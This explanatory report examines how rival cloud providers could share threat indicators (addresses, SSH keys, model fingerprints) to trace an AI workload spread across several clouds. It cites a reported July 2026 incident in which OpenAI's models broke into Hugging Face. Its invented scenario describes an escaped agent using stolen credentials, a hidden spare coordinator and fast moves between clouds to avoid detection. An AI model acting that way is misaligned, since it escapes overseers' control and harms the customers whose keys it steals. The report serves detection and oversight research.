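# Sharing threat indicators between cloud providers to trace one workload across many clouds

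## Why one provider cannot see the whole of a workload

Threat indicators are small pieces of data that point to a particular danger on a computer network, such as an internet address, a login key or a code computed from a malicious file. When one organization shares an indicator with another, the recipient can search its own systems for it. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies have shared such data for years, mostly to keep intruders out of their own networks. Cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet, could use the same method to trace a single job whose parts run on several providers' machines at once.

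The workload might be an AI system that has escaped its operator's control, or one that somebody runs in secret. AI systems have already operated on machines they had no permission to use, as when OpenAI's models broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. If such a system ran on machines at three or four cloud providers, each provider would hold only its own part of the evidence. No publicly known scheme exists for combining those parts, and most of the relevant knowledge comes from neighboring fields.

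### What customers rent

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards institute, describes the cloud as a shared pool of servers, storage and other resources that customers can take and release over a network, quickly and with little or no involvement from the provider's staff. A customer with a working payment card can start machines in another country within minutes, without speaking to anyone at the provider.

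A tenant is a customer account and everything that runs under it, and a provider hosts many tenants in the same buildings. A workload is the programs, data and rented machines that together do one job for one operator. One tenant may run fifty workloads, and a single workload may be split across several tenants, at one provider or at many.

The basic unit that cloud customers rent is a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer. A program called a hypervisor splits a physical server into many virtual machines and keeps them apart. According to NIST's *Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS)*, the customer controls the operating system, storage and applications, while the provider controls the equipment underneath. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI models can also be shared. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes an Nvidia technique that physically divides one GPU into isolated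 parts, each with its own memory.

A container, which packs a program together with the files it needs, is lighter than a virtual machine. If a customer runs containers inside its own virtual machine, the provider sees only the virtual machine. If the provider runs them as a managed service, it also sees each one start and stop, and it often stores the packed file they start from. With a serverless function, the customer uploads code, which the provider runs briefly whenever an event triggers it. The provider holds the code and supplies the operating system. Serverless functions suit brief tasks, and *SkyServe* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2024) noted that Lambda, the serverless product of Amazon Web Services (AWS), did not yet offer GPUs, so a large model is more likely to run on virtual machines, with serverless functions supporting it.

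### What a provider can and cannot see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) sorts the data that providers hold into five groups, based on interviews and the privacy policies of large and small companies. The first is customer information, which covers names, billing addresses, card details, and the devices and internet addresses from which people log in. Customers can fake much of it. The second is billing records, which give the type and number of machines and the hours of use, and which customers would find hard to falsify. The third is power draw and traffic, measured across groups of machines. The fourth, which some providers collect, is how hard each AI chip is working. The fifth is the workload's code and data, which providers typically cannot inspect or keep, by design.

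Two kinds of record matter most for tracing. Network flow records show which address sent data to which other address, how much, and when. They leave out the content, which is usually encrypted anyway. Control logs list each command an account issues, such as starting a machine or creating a key, and the address it came from.

Usage measurements also let a provider make a fair guess at what sort of job is running. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs, that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that real clouds are messier than the test data and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high to act on. Even a correct finding that a tenant is running a language model would not link that tenant to a machine at a competitor, because thousands of tenants run language models.

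Cloud providers differ in whether they can look inside a customer's running machine. Google Cloud has a service that reads the memory of virtual machines from the hypervisor, for customers who have it enabled. It does this when a machine starts and every 30 minutes after that, and compares the memory with codes computed from known cryptocurrency-mining software. AWS built its servers so that no person or system can read the memory of a customer's machine. This is unusual, since typical commercial hypervisors, according to AWS, give administrators full access. Google could therefore search some customers' machines for an indicator that consists of a pattern in memory, but AWS could not use it.

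Confidential computing is the extreme case. AWS defines it as specialized hardware that protects code and data from outside access during processing, and the outsider customers most often worry about is the cloud operator. Google's memory scanner cannot read machines protected this way, and Google Cloud now extends the protection to AI work on GPUs. The provider can still see the account, the bill, the control log and the network flows.

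### How a workload comes to be on several clouds

Honest operators spread their workloads across providers for commercial reasons. The most powerful GPUs are often in short supply, and providers offer different models. Of the five GPU models compared in *Coral* (Mei, Pan and colleagues, 2026), AWS offered all five, the smaller provider RunPod four and Google Cloud three. Providers also sell spare capacity as "spot" machines at 8 to 50 percent of the normal price, but can take them back at two minutes' notice or less. In one AWS record that Mao and colleagues analyzed, a whole region had no spot GPUs available 33 percent of the time. Their software keeps a service running by spreading copies of a model across regions and clouds and renting full-price machines when necessary. This costs 43 percent less on average than using only full-price machines.

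*SkyNomad* (2026) also reports that simultaneous withdrawals of spot capacity were rare across 13 Google regions, so a job that can move nearly always finds somewhere to run. The study covered only one company's cloud, but the same logic applies across providers. Running copies on several clouds also means that no single outage stops them all. The SkyServe software is free to download and would work as well for a hidden operator as for an honest one.

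The way such systems divide the work makes tracing harder. Mei and colleagues keep each copy of a model within one region because delays of 10 to 100 milliseconds or more between regions make splitting it inefficient. Systems that span several clouds therefore usually spread whole copies across them. These copies exchange little data, since each can answer requests on its own, as Mao and colleagues note. An analyst who watches one provider's network for heavy traffic to the rest of the workload may find only light traffic to a coordinating machine.

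Thieves end up on several clouds because they use whatever accounts the stolen keys give them access to. SentinelOne's *PCPJack* describes a worm (a program that spreads by itself) with separate modules for extracting credentials, looking up cloud address ranges and scanning them. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who used language models to automate harvesting credentials and got from a developer's own computer to full control of a cloud environment in under 72 hours. An AI system acting alone could do the same, and stolen keys may suit it best, since it would need neither a bank card nor identity papers.

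The Hacker News (2025) reports on a campaign that Amazon's monitoring first detected on November 2, 2025. The attackers had mining software running within 10 minutes of getting in, and they sent commands from a hosting company outside AWS. AWS engineers recognized the campaign when they found similar techniques in several customers' accounts, which they could compare because all the accounts were at AWS. Heim and colleagues call detection relatively straightforward when a job is spread over one company's data centers, but when it spans several companies, nobody has the combined records.

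They are less worried that a developer could hide the training of a next-generation model by keeping each provider's share below a reporting threshold, because the developer would need more than ten providers with enough capacity. That argument does not apply to running copies of a finished model, which takes far less hardware and may need only three ordinary accounts.

### An invented workload on three clouds

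Suppose a language model runs as an agent, carrying out tasks over the internet, and its parts sit at three competing companies. A coordinator at Cloud A hands out tasks and collects results. The model itself runs at Cloud B, on GPUs charged to an architecture firm whose access key somebody stole. Cloud C hosts small helper programs and a spare coordinator that does nothing until the first one fails. By the end of the first day, each company's staff could know roughly this:

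| | What runs there | What staff can see | What staff cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | The coordinator, on one small virtual machine; a stored copy of the model file | An unknown company's name, a prepaid card, a small bill; light traffic with addresses at Clouds B and C | What the messages contain; which tenants are behind the other addresses |
| Cloud B | Copies of the model on 16 GPUs | A long-standing customer that has never used GPUs and now uses 16; orders from an unfamiliar address; traffic with one address at Cloud A | Whether the firm ordered the machines; anything at Cloud C |
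| Cloud C | Serverless functions that fetch web pages and send messages; the spare coordinator, on a confidential virtual machine | A different unknown name, a free-trial credit, thousands of short runs; traffic with one address at Cloud A | The memory of the confidential machine; anything at Cloud B |

Only Cloud B has much reason for alarm. Cloud A's tenant looks like any small business with a web server, and Cloud C's looks like a student trying out a free offer. When Cloud B's staff call the architecture firm, they learn that it ordered nothing. The firm is a real customer and can give permission to examine the disks, which would not be possible if the operator had opened the account under a false name. On the disks, the staff find the program that starts each copy of the model, a login key and the coordinator's address at Cloud A.

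### From first detection to confirmed match

Each of those finds is an indicator, a piece of data that suggests a particular threat is present. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), the US government's standard advice on the subject, uses the word for traces of an attack that is coming, under way or already past. It is written for organizations defending their own networks. A cloud provider would be searching machines that its customers rent and regard as private, which raises legal and commercial questions that the guide's typical reader faces to a lesser degree.

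Cloud B, which found the workload first and sends out indicators, is the originating provider. Clouds A and C, which get them and search their own systems, are receiving providers. Between the first alarm and a confirmed match lie eight steps:

1. Staff or software at the originating provider notice something wrong with a tenant.
2. The provider searches its own systems for other tenants that belong to the same workload.
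3. Analysts choose the indicators, leaving out any that many unrelated customers share.
4. Lawyers and managers decide what may leave the company, and who may have it.
5. The provider sends the indicators.
6. The receiving provider checks who sent them and that nobody has altered them, and ranks them against its other work.
7. It searches its account records and logs, and whatever stored files or memory it can reach.
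8. An analyst decides whether a hit belongs to the workload or is a false match, meaning that it points to a tenant who has nothing to do with the threat.

In the example, one pass is not enough. Cloud A can look up which tenant holds the coordinator's address and follow that tenant's flow records to Cloud C. Cloud B had no evidence of Cloud C, so Cloud A has to become an originating provider and start again from step 2. If each cloud's evidence leads only to the next cloud, uncovering a workload on *n* clouds takes *n* − 1 rounds. At two days a round, a workload on three clouds takes four days to uncover. Cloud B could shorten this by sending its indicators to every provider at once, but that helps only if something it found, perhaps the login key, also appears in records that Cloud C can search. How long each kind of identifier stays the same therefore matters a good deal.

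Providers already share some threat information by private arrangement. In August 2025, AWS's *Amazon disrupts watering hole campaign by Russia’s APT29* described how Amazon's security team had disrupted APT29, a group associated with Russia's foreign intelligence service that was luring visitors of hacked websites to its own pages. Amazon isolated the group's rented machines, worked with the network company Cloudflare against its domain names, and passed information to Microsoft. Amazon kept tracking the group when the group moved to another cloud provider. The case shows that rivals will cooperate, but this search was easier than the one in the example. The group's pages had to be public for the trick to work, and anyone can look up a domain name, whereas a coordinator that talks only to its own machines does not need to be publicly visible.

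Standing arrangements for sharing are less developed. The Atlantic Council (2026) found no mechanism for identifying software flaws common to several cloud platforms, even though that involves far less customer data than tracing a tenant. Johnson and colleagues advise organizations to sign sharing agreements before an incident, because an incident is a bad time to negotiate. For cloud providers, that would mean settling most of step 4 in advance.

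The question is whether competing companies can finish these steps before the answer goes stale, which happens once the coordinator has moved and its old address belongs to somebody else. Moving can be quick. Mao and colleagues needed 183 seconds to start an AWS machine from a prepared image and bring a small language model into service on it. Larger models take longer, and finding a free GPU adds time. Even so, the workload can move in minutes or hours, while steps 3, 4 and 8 have to wait for people.

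Sharing indicators helps providers find the parts of a workload, which is a separate job from shutting them down. Any provider can easily revoke a tenant's access, but doing so too early can ruin the search. If Cloud B switches off the 16 GPUs within the first hour, the coordinator loses contact with them and can rent others elsewhere, much as APT29 registered new domain names after Amazon stepped in. But the agent keeps working at the architecture firm's expense for as long as Cloud B waits. A complete list of the parts would let the three companies shut them all down in the same minute, though they would still have to agree on who gives the order.

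## Four views on whether sharing would work

Informed people disagree about whether rival companies could ever assemble a complete list of a workload's parts, and most of them formed their opinions while thinking about other problems. Business lobbies are concerned with hackers, the technology industry's child-safety association with child abusers, and critics of sharing mostly with online speech. The people who have written directly about customers splitting AI work among providers are mainly researchers who want to regulate AI through the computers it needs. The positions overlap, since several people who want new legal duties also want more sharing.

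### Companies will share if the law protects them

According to this view, companies already have a good reason to share, because whoever attacks one will probably attack another, but legal risk stops them. If a provider passes a tenant's details to a competitor, the tenant could sue or a competition authority could investigate. The provider avoids both risks by not sharing. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) to protect companies that exchange threat data with one another or with the government. The law will expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it.

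Business associations make this case most strongly. Business Roundtable argues in *Reauthorizing CISA 2015 Would Safeguard America’s Defenses Against Evolving Cyber Threats* that legal protection gives organizations the confidence to share. The Protecting America’s Cyber Networks Coalition (2025), a partnership of associations from nearly every sector of the US economy, focused its appeal to Congress mainly on foreign criminals who use phishing and ransomware.

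By November 2026, AI had become central to the argument. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 groups asked Congress for a ten-year renewal. The groups wrote that AI systems now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders can keep up only by sharing fast and widely, and that defenders will do so only if they are sure of the law. Their letter is about attackers using AI as a tool, which is a different problem from an AI workload that has spread over several clouds, though faster sharing would help with both.

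The best evidence for voluntary sharing comes from child protection. The Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* makes the case for Lantern, a program through which companies send each other indicators, which it calls signals, about the sexual abuse of children. Each member decides which signals to send and receive, and investigates for itself before acting on one. The Tech Coalition argues that because offenders use several services, no company can deal with them alone. Its chief executive, Litton, writes in *Child safety is a defining test for the tech industry* that offenders exploit the gaps between platforms.

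The Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* describes a case much like the invented workload on three clouds. Meta traced payments and shared its findings. The payments company Block then identified 18 Cash App accounts that it suspected of buying or selling abuse material, and Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts linked to the case. Each company found its part of one network using information it could not have collected alone.

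The analogy to fighting child abuse is close in method, but cloud providers have less motive to share. Nearly everyone agrees that child abuse is a crime, and a company gains public credit for fighting it. A cloud provider that hosts part of a hidden AI workload has a paying customer and, unless somebody can show that a key was stolen, perhaps no evidence of a crime. Legal protection would make sharing safer for that provider, but it would not give the provider a reason to have an analyst spend a week on a competitor's problem.

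### Duties to identify customers must come first

The Atlantic Council's position falls between this view and the last one. It wants Congress to renew the 2015 Act, because even short lapses disrupt long-standing cooperation. It also wants the government to set up an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, a membership body through which firms exchange threat information. But it calls the industry's own efforts fragmented and wants rules that compel cloud providers to be more open about flaws in the cloud software that runs AI. In 2024 Microsoft and Google agreed to publish standard identifiers only for critical flaws in their cloud services. If companies can choose what to reveal about their own products, they might be just as selective in what they share about their tenants.

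The most developed proposals are modelled on banking's know-your-customer rules, which require banks to identify their clients, watch their accounts and report suspicious activity. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose similar duties for companies that rent out computing power. The government would set the threshold for these duties as a total number of calculations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train.

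A provider can calculate this total from its billing records and the speed of each chip. It would get a warning when a customer reached, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Before the customer crossed the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the identity of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would check these details against government registers, report customers who match a high-risk profile, and keep a record of customers it turned away.

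Egan and Heim expect customers to evade the threshold in their scheme. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 a day, some clients divided their money among several accounts or days, a practice called structuring. An AI developer could similarly buy a little computing power from each of several providers. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to share information, and they ask US competition authorities to explain how competitors can do this lawfully. This sharing would rely on customer identities that the providers had already checked.

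The history of banking is also why Egan and Heim prefer mandatory reporting to voluntary cooperation. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, although customers also became more evasive. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with rules against financial crime in 2022, but Egan and Heim expect a far smaller burden in the cloud, where only a few customers would reach the threshold.

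Heim, Egan and colleagues extended the proposal in 2024. Their version would cover domestic customers as well as the foreign ones covered by a rule the US Commerce Department had just proposed. Providers would also check what customers declare about their work and cut off those who break the rules. To catch a developer who starts training a model at one provider and continues at another, providers would record how fast each customer uses computing power as well as the running total. The total at each provider might stay below the threshold, but the rate would show that the customer was working at the scale of a major training run.

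These proposals concern AI workloads, but mostly ones much larger than a hidden operator needs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ calculations. Heim and colleagues work out that reaching it takes about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days. At the same rate, the 16 GPUs at Cloud B in the invented example would need more than 900 years. Egan and Heim say they have left the running of finished models for later work.

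Two of their ideas would also apply to customers below the threshold. One is a light identity check for every cloud customer, with the full inquiry only above the threshold. The other appears in a footnote about an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out more machines. If every customer had to be a genuine legal entity, such a model could not rent machines in its own name. That requirement would have blocked the invented company at Cloud A and the free-trial account at Cloud C, provided the checks could spot false papers, but not the operator at Cloud B, who used a real customer's stolen key. Identity checks therefore work better against an AI system that opens its own accounts than against one that steals other people's.

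### Identifiers change too easily

Many network defenders complain that attackers change their addresses and files faster than anyone can list them. An operator gets a new address by renting a new machine, and changing one bit of a file gives it a new cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the file's contents). Companies that receive lists of addresses and hashes may therefore learn only where a workload used to be. People who take this problem seriously would rather spend the effort on detecting behavior, which is harder to change, and on stopping dangerous systems before they leave the company that built them.

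Heim and colleagues provide evidence for the first half of that program, although they also favor identity checks and sharing. They expect the training of a leading AI model to have a recognizable pattern, in which tens of thousands of chips work at a nearly constant rate, exchange data with one another in regular ways and send little to the outside internet. A customer could disguise some of this, but probably only by slowing the work, whereas giving a false name takes almost no effort.

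Behavior also gave away the mining campaign that Amazon detected in November 2025. But a small AI workload has a much less distinctive pattern than a training run. Sixteen GPUs answering requests for a hidden agent look much like sixteen doing the same for a shop's customer-service program. Suppose a provider has 10,000 tenants using GPUs, one of which runs part of the workload, and its detection software wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Staff would have to investigate about 500 innocent tenants alongside the guilty one. Even a short-lived indicator from another company could cut that list to a few names, so behavioral detection and sharing may work better together than either does alone.

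Companies can also share descriptions of behavior, as Lantern members already do when, for example, they report attempts to move a conversation with a child to another service. These descriptions stay useful longer than addresses, but companies must first agree on what they cover, which isn't necessary for comparing addresses. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights for the Tech Coalition, pointed out that grooming has no standard definition, which makes signals about it harder to share than signals about known images. A signal such as "behaves like an escaped AI agent" would be even harder to share.

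If control at the source keeps a system from getting out, nobody has to trace it. Cloud providers contribute by securing the buildings and networks where many models are trained. Heim and colleagues judge that good security at both the provider and the customer protects well against opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not against expert attackers backed by a government. Control at the source also cannot help with a model that its developer has published for anyone to download. It would reduce the number of cases that need tracing, perhaps by a lot, but would not help trace the rest.

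### Sharing among rivals concentrates power

In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, Douek (2020) uses the title term for arrangements in which online platforms jointly remove material or users without adequate oversight. She writes about speech, and her main examples are child abuse images, terrorist propaganda and foreign influence campaigns. She accepts that competition alone will not solve these problems, because people banned from one platform move to another. She objects to companies building systems for joint action during a crisis and leaving accountability for later.

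Much of her argument is about how such schemes grow. Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed a tool for recognizing known images of child abuse in 2009, and platforms began checking uploads against shared databases of those images. When governments and others proposed the same method for terrorist material in 2016, platform executives hesitated, partly because they feared that governments would use a central database to silence opponents. By the end of that year, the executives had announced such a database. People then called for extending the model to influence campaigns, faked videos and hate speech. A database built to find escaped AI systems could grow in the same way, for example to cover unlicensed models first and then customers from disfavored countries.

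Douek identifies four drawbacks. The first is that nobody can easily tell who made a decision, so one company's mistake spreads to all of them and the person it harms does not know whom to ask. In 2008 a British watchdog added the cover of a rock album to its list of child abuse images, the category where definitions are clearest. Internet companies then blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most people in Britain could not edit Wikipedia.

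Announcing a joint effort also makes decisions look sounder than they are. After the 2019 massacre in Christchurch, the companies reported adding more than 800 hashes to their terrorism database, but outsiders could not check what content the hashes represented. Openness can even be a disadvantage. Only Twitter published its data on a Chinese influence campaign against protesters in Hong Kong, and it took most of the criticism for accounts removed by mistake.

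Large companies also gain power over small ones. Members of the terrorism database do not have to remove everything that matches, but small companies rarely have the staff to review each match, so in practice they accept the larger companies' judgment. Finally, when every platform sets the same limits, the public may think that each chose them independently.

The last of these drawbacks matters less for cloud providers, because they would be looking for machines, not deciding which opinions people may read. Whether a server belongs to a workload is also a question of fact, unlike whether a video glorifies terrorism. But somebody has to decide which workloads deserve a search. Most people would agree about a system that escaped from a laboratory and stole computing power, but they might not agree about an agent that an anonymous paying customer runs with a model anyone can download. The consequences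 of a mistake are also greater, because a business may have to close if every major cloud provider cuts it off at once.

Civil liberties groups have objected to central control of this kind for years. Douek quotes Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who said that she "wouldn't want a central location where censorship decisions get made." BSR raised a related concern that Lantern's shared database of user information may attract police forces from around the world. The Tech Coalition does not let governments, police, charities or researchers join Lantern. This keeps the police from accessing the data directly, but it also excludes the independent people best placed to notice abuses.

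Competition strengthens the argument in the case of cloud providers. The largest providers also build AI models or have close financial ties to companies that do. Google develops its own models, Microsoft has backed OpenAI, and Amazon has backed Anthropic. Heim and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024, and they worry that a provider and its partner would have reason to collude in false reports. A customer that competes with one of these developers might also worry that a warning about its workload would reveal to its rivals what it was doing, or give them an excuse to turn it away.

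Douek thinks cooperation is justified when the material is illegal and fairly easy to define, and when small companies could not build the tools themselves. A review in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes her essay as a study of a difficult trade-off. One man in Poland ran the file-sharing site JustPaste.it, which supporters of Islamic State had begun to use. He might have had to remove everything in Arabic, but joining the shared database gave him a less drastic option. Douek wants independent experts to audit such schemes, and she wants a single appeal to correct an error for every member. Similarly, a small cloud provider that received a precise indicator could examine one tenant and leave the rest alone.

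### What would change their minds

People who hold these views disagree partly about predictions, some of which evidence could settle. The most basic is how long identifiers last. If investigators of real incidents found that at least one searchable identifier, such as a login key or the file containing the model, usually survived a move between clouds, that would weaken the argument that sharing is futile. If they repeatedly found that everything changed within a day, that would seriously weaken the argument for voluntary sharing. It would also seriously weaken the argument for identity checks, unless the owner's verified name was the one thing that stayed the same.

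Speed matters because even a durable identifier is useless if it arrives after the workload has finished its job. The business groups believe that legal uncertainty slows companies down. Their view would be weaker if companies with full legal protection still took days to send and check an indicator because their analysts were busy. A record of companies regularly sending and checking indicators in an hour or two would count against the view that people will always be too slow.

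The 2015 Act lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress later extended it temporarily. The gap was a natural experiment on whether companies participate without legal protection. If they shared much less during the lapse, the case for that protection is strong, but if they shared about as much as before, the law matters less than its supporters say. The case for imposing duties first would weaken if a voluntary program came to include nearly every company that rents out GPUs. The Atlantic Council doubts that newer AI-focused providers all have mature security teams, and a hidden operator needs only one careless host. However, Egan and Heim concede that strict rules in one country may drive customers to others, and evidence of such a migration would weaken their case for acting before other governments do.

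The privacy dispute depends on how much the companies have to reveal. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method by which two parties learn which entries their lists have in common and little else. If providers could use it on millions of accounts at a tolerable cost, much of the critics' objection to a central store of customer data would no longer apply. They would still want to know who chose the entries. If a useful search required names, payment details and traffic records for customers under no suspicion, some supporters of sharing would probably come to oppose it.

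If competition authorities stated clearly that rivals may exchange indicators about tenants, the companies would have one less reason to wait. That statement would not reassure someone who expects the largest providers to misuse the data, but an audit might, if it showed that only security staff saw the indicators and that no sales team acted on them. A single proven case of a provider using a shared warning to drive out a competitor's customer would increase distrust, and might persuade even the business lobbies to accept an outside supervisor.

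Douek says the accuracy of the technology should be one factor in deciding hard cases, so she would probably be somewhat more open to a scheme that made few false matches and corrected them quickly. Companies also have reason to want accurate signals. BSR warned that members of Lantern might stop using it if they came to distrust the signals, and a cloud provider that had wrongly shut down a hospital's servers on a rival's advice would be slow to act on the next warning. To measure the error rate, providers would have to count both the matches that led to action and those that proved wrong, and let an outsider check the count.

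## Which identifiers stay the same from one cloud to another

The program, login key and address that Cloud B's staff found are more useful to another provider if the operator can't change them quickly. The same value must also appear in records that the other provider's staff can search, and few innocent tenants should share it. Many identifiers that work well inside one company fail one of these tests at another.

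### The pyramid of pain

Network defenders often rank indicators with *The Pyramid of Pain* (Bianco, 2013), a diagram that orders them by how much trouble an attacker has when defenders learn to recognize and block them. File hashes are at the bottom and IP addresses just above them, because both are so easy to change. Domain names are slightly harder to replace, because somebody has to register and pay for a new one, which can take a day or two to become visible across the internet.

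Artifacts are in the middle. They are small distinctive traces, such as an odd program name in web requests. The attacker has to work out which trace gave the program away and fix it. Tools are higher, because replacing one takes research, development and practice. Tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning the attacker's whole way of working, are at the top. An attacker who can no longer use those must learn new ones or give up.

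Bianco's ranking measures how much trouble blocking an indicator causes the operator. A provider that searches secretly without blocking anything gives the operator no special reason to change an address, so indicators near the bottom may last longer in such a search than on a public blocklist. The indicators at the top last longest but are the least specific, since many unrelated groups work in the same way. Bianco calls hashes, which are at the bottom, the most accurate indicators. His diagram has no level for payment cards, customer accounts or access keys, which a cloud provider holds but a network defender rarely sees.

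### What each identifier is worth to another provider

The lifetimes and costs below are rough estimates for ordinary cloud use.

| Identifier | Who can see it | How unique it is | How long it lasts | What it costs to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | The provider that assigned it; any network that exchanges traffic with it | One tenant at a time for most rented machines; thousands of people for some proxies | Minutes to months | Almost nothing |
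| Domain name | Anyone who knows the name; a provider whose lookup service the tenant uses | Usually one owner | Days to years | A small fee and a short wait |
| TLS client fingerprint | A network operator that inspects the first message of a connection | Low, because all users of the same software share it | Until the software changes | Some technical work |
| SSH public key | A provider that stores it; anyone who has the key and can reach the machine | Practically unique | Often as long as the operation | Little for one machine, more for thousands |
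| Container image digest | A provider that stores or starts the image | Exact, but a popular public image has many users | Until the next rebuild | A rebuild |
| Hash of a model weight file | Anyone allowed to read the file | Exact, but everyone who downloads a public model has the same file | Until somebody converts or retrains the model | Some computing time |
| API key or other credential | The company that issued it; anyone who can read the disk or code where it sits | Unique | Minutes to years | Little if the operator has a spare; otherwise a new account or another theft |
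| Payment details | The provider's billing staff and its payment processor | One card or bank account | Months to years | The price of a prepaid card; much more for a bank account |
| Contact details | The provider's account staff | One person or firm, if genuine | Months to years | Nothing for an email address; much more for checked identity papers |
| Pattern of behavior | A provider with good logs and usage measurements | Low alone, higher in combination | Longest of all | A redesign of the workload |

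An IP address means little without the time it was in use. *Cloud Watching* (2023) points out that cloud providers assign addresses at random and recycle them, so an address that a student holds today may have belonged to a bank last month. If the originating provider includes the hours when the workload used the address, the receiving provider can look up who held it then and search its flow records for tenants that exchanged traffic with it. Both searches work after the workload has moved, for as long as the provider keeps the records, so an expired address can still be good evidence even though it is useless for blocking.

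Shared addresses are a bigger problem. In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) studied requests to one of the largest content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors. Over 40 percent of the traffic came from less than 2 percent of the active addresses, each shared by many users. Cloud networks accounted for 14 percent of this shared traffic, mostly because of proxy services, which pass on other people's connections. If an operator sends commands through a proxy, thousands of unrelated people may also be using the address in the control log.

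A TLS fingerprint can stay the same when a workload moves to another cloud, because it depends on the workload's software. TLS is the standard that encrypts most web traffic. A program opens each TLS connection with an unencrypted message that lists the encryption methods it supports, and analysts can turn the details of that message into a short code called a fingerprint. According to *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026), one fingerprint matched many samples of the malware Dyre, and the method can group related malware even when addresses, domains and certificates change.

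In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on AI agents by sending 12 tools, six of them web agents driven by language models, to test websites they had set up. By combining TLS fingerprints with request headers and browser details, they could tell every agent apart from human visitors and from the other agents. Features meant to disguise the agents often made them easier to detect. But a website can read the headers and browser details because it decrypts the traffic, while a cloud provider that only carries the traffic gets just the TLS message and the addresses. The provider would learn which software a tenant probably uses, but many honest tenants may use the same agent.

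SSH keys are more promising. Administrators use SSH to log in to remote machines. The server stores a list of accepted public keys, and the person logging in proves that they hold the private key matching one of them. Most servers request this proof only if the offered public key is on the list. Anyone who has an attacker's public key can therefore check whether a machine would accept it, without being able to log in.

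Munteanu, Smaragdakis and colleagues did this across the whole internet in *Catch-22* (2025). The security company Bitdefender gave them 52 keys it had collected from attacks, and they found at least one of them on more than 21,700 systems in 1,649 networks. A shorter article by the team gives a lower count of more than 16,000 servers. To avoid false matches, they first offered each server a newly made key that no machine should recognize. About 0.2 percent responded to that key too, and the team excluded them.

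This search works because attackers reuse keys. Munteanu and colleagues argue that attackers could make a separate key for every machine, but that managing thousands of keys is too much trouble. This argument applies better to human criminals than to an AI agent, which might manage that many keys easily. The method also needs a machine that accepts SSH connections from outside, which serverless functions do not. However, many providers keep the public keys that customers choose when starting a machine, and could search those records without contacting the machines.

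Where other credentials work depends on who issued them. The access key stolen from the architecture firm works only at Cloud B, so it would normally appear only in Cloud B's control logs. A key for an outside service, such as a code library or a paid AI model, could be in use on all three clouds. The cloud providers might not see this key, because it travels inside encrypted connections, but the company that issued it could list every address that used it. That company may therefore see more of the whole workload than any of the cloud providers.

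Providers already have plenty of account data to compare. Heim and colleagues report that providers may collect phone numbers, bank accounts, tax numbers, government identity papers, and the time zone and language of a customer's device. They also report that providers exchange some records with other companies to prevent fraud, so sharing account data would not be entirely new. Card numbers are harder to compare because many companies keep only a substitute code from their payment processor, and two companies may hold different codes for the same card.

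### Why a small change defeats a hash

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, splits a file into 64-byte blocks and scrambles each block in 64 rounds, using the result from the previous block. A change anywhere in the file affects everything computed after it, so flipping one bit changes about half of the 256 bits in the final hash.

Identical files always produce the same code, and different files almost never do. Among *n* different files, the probability that any two share a code by accident is about *n*²/2²⁵⁷, or roughly 4 in 10⁴⁸ for a quadrillion files. Two files with the same code are therefore almost certainly identical. Different codes show that the files differ, but not by how much.

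A container image digest is a hash of this kind, computed from a list of the image's layers. Rebuilding an image often changes the digest even when nobody has edited the program, because the build process records the time. Each layer has its own hash, and some layers may stay the same after a rebuild. The unchanged layers are often standard components, such as an operating system, that thousands of other tenants also use.

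A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Operators often quantize a model, storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to about 4, and the new file's hash is unrelated to the original's. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that pruning, which removes parts of a model, also alters the weights directly.

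Fine-tuning, or training a model further on new examples, also changes the weights. One popular method stores the changes in a small separate file and leaves the original untouched, so the old hash still matches. Honest operators do all of these things to save money or improve results, so hash matching can fail even when nobody is trying to avoid detection.

Perceptual hashes tolerate changes to pictures and video, and Bianco describes "fuzzy" hashes that remain similar when a file changes moderately. Fuzzy hashes help identify variants of a program, but they will probably not match a model's weights before and after quantization, which rewrites nearly the whole file.

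### Recognizing a model that has changed

Researchers have therefore looked for traits that a model keeps when its file changes. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, give a model 200 fixed pieces of text and record its internal state, a long list of numbers, after each of its layers. If *h*ₗ is the state before layer *l*, they calculate how strongly that layer changes it:

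ρₗ = ‖*h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ‖ / ‖*h*ₗ‖

The fingerprint also includes how ρ changes from one layer to the next and how far the state has moved from its starting point. It is less than 0.3 megabytes, small enough to send easily to another company. Two models count as related if their fingerprints have a similarity score of at least 0.5.

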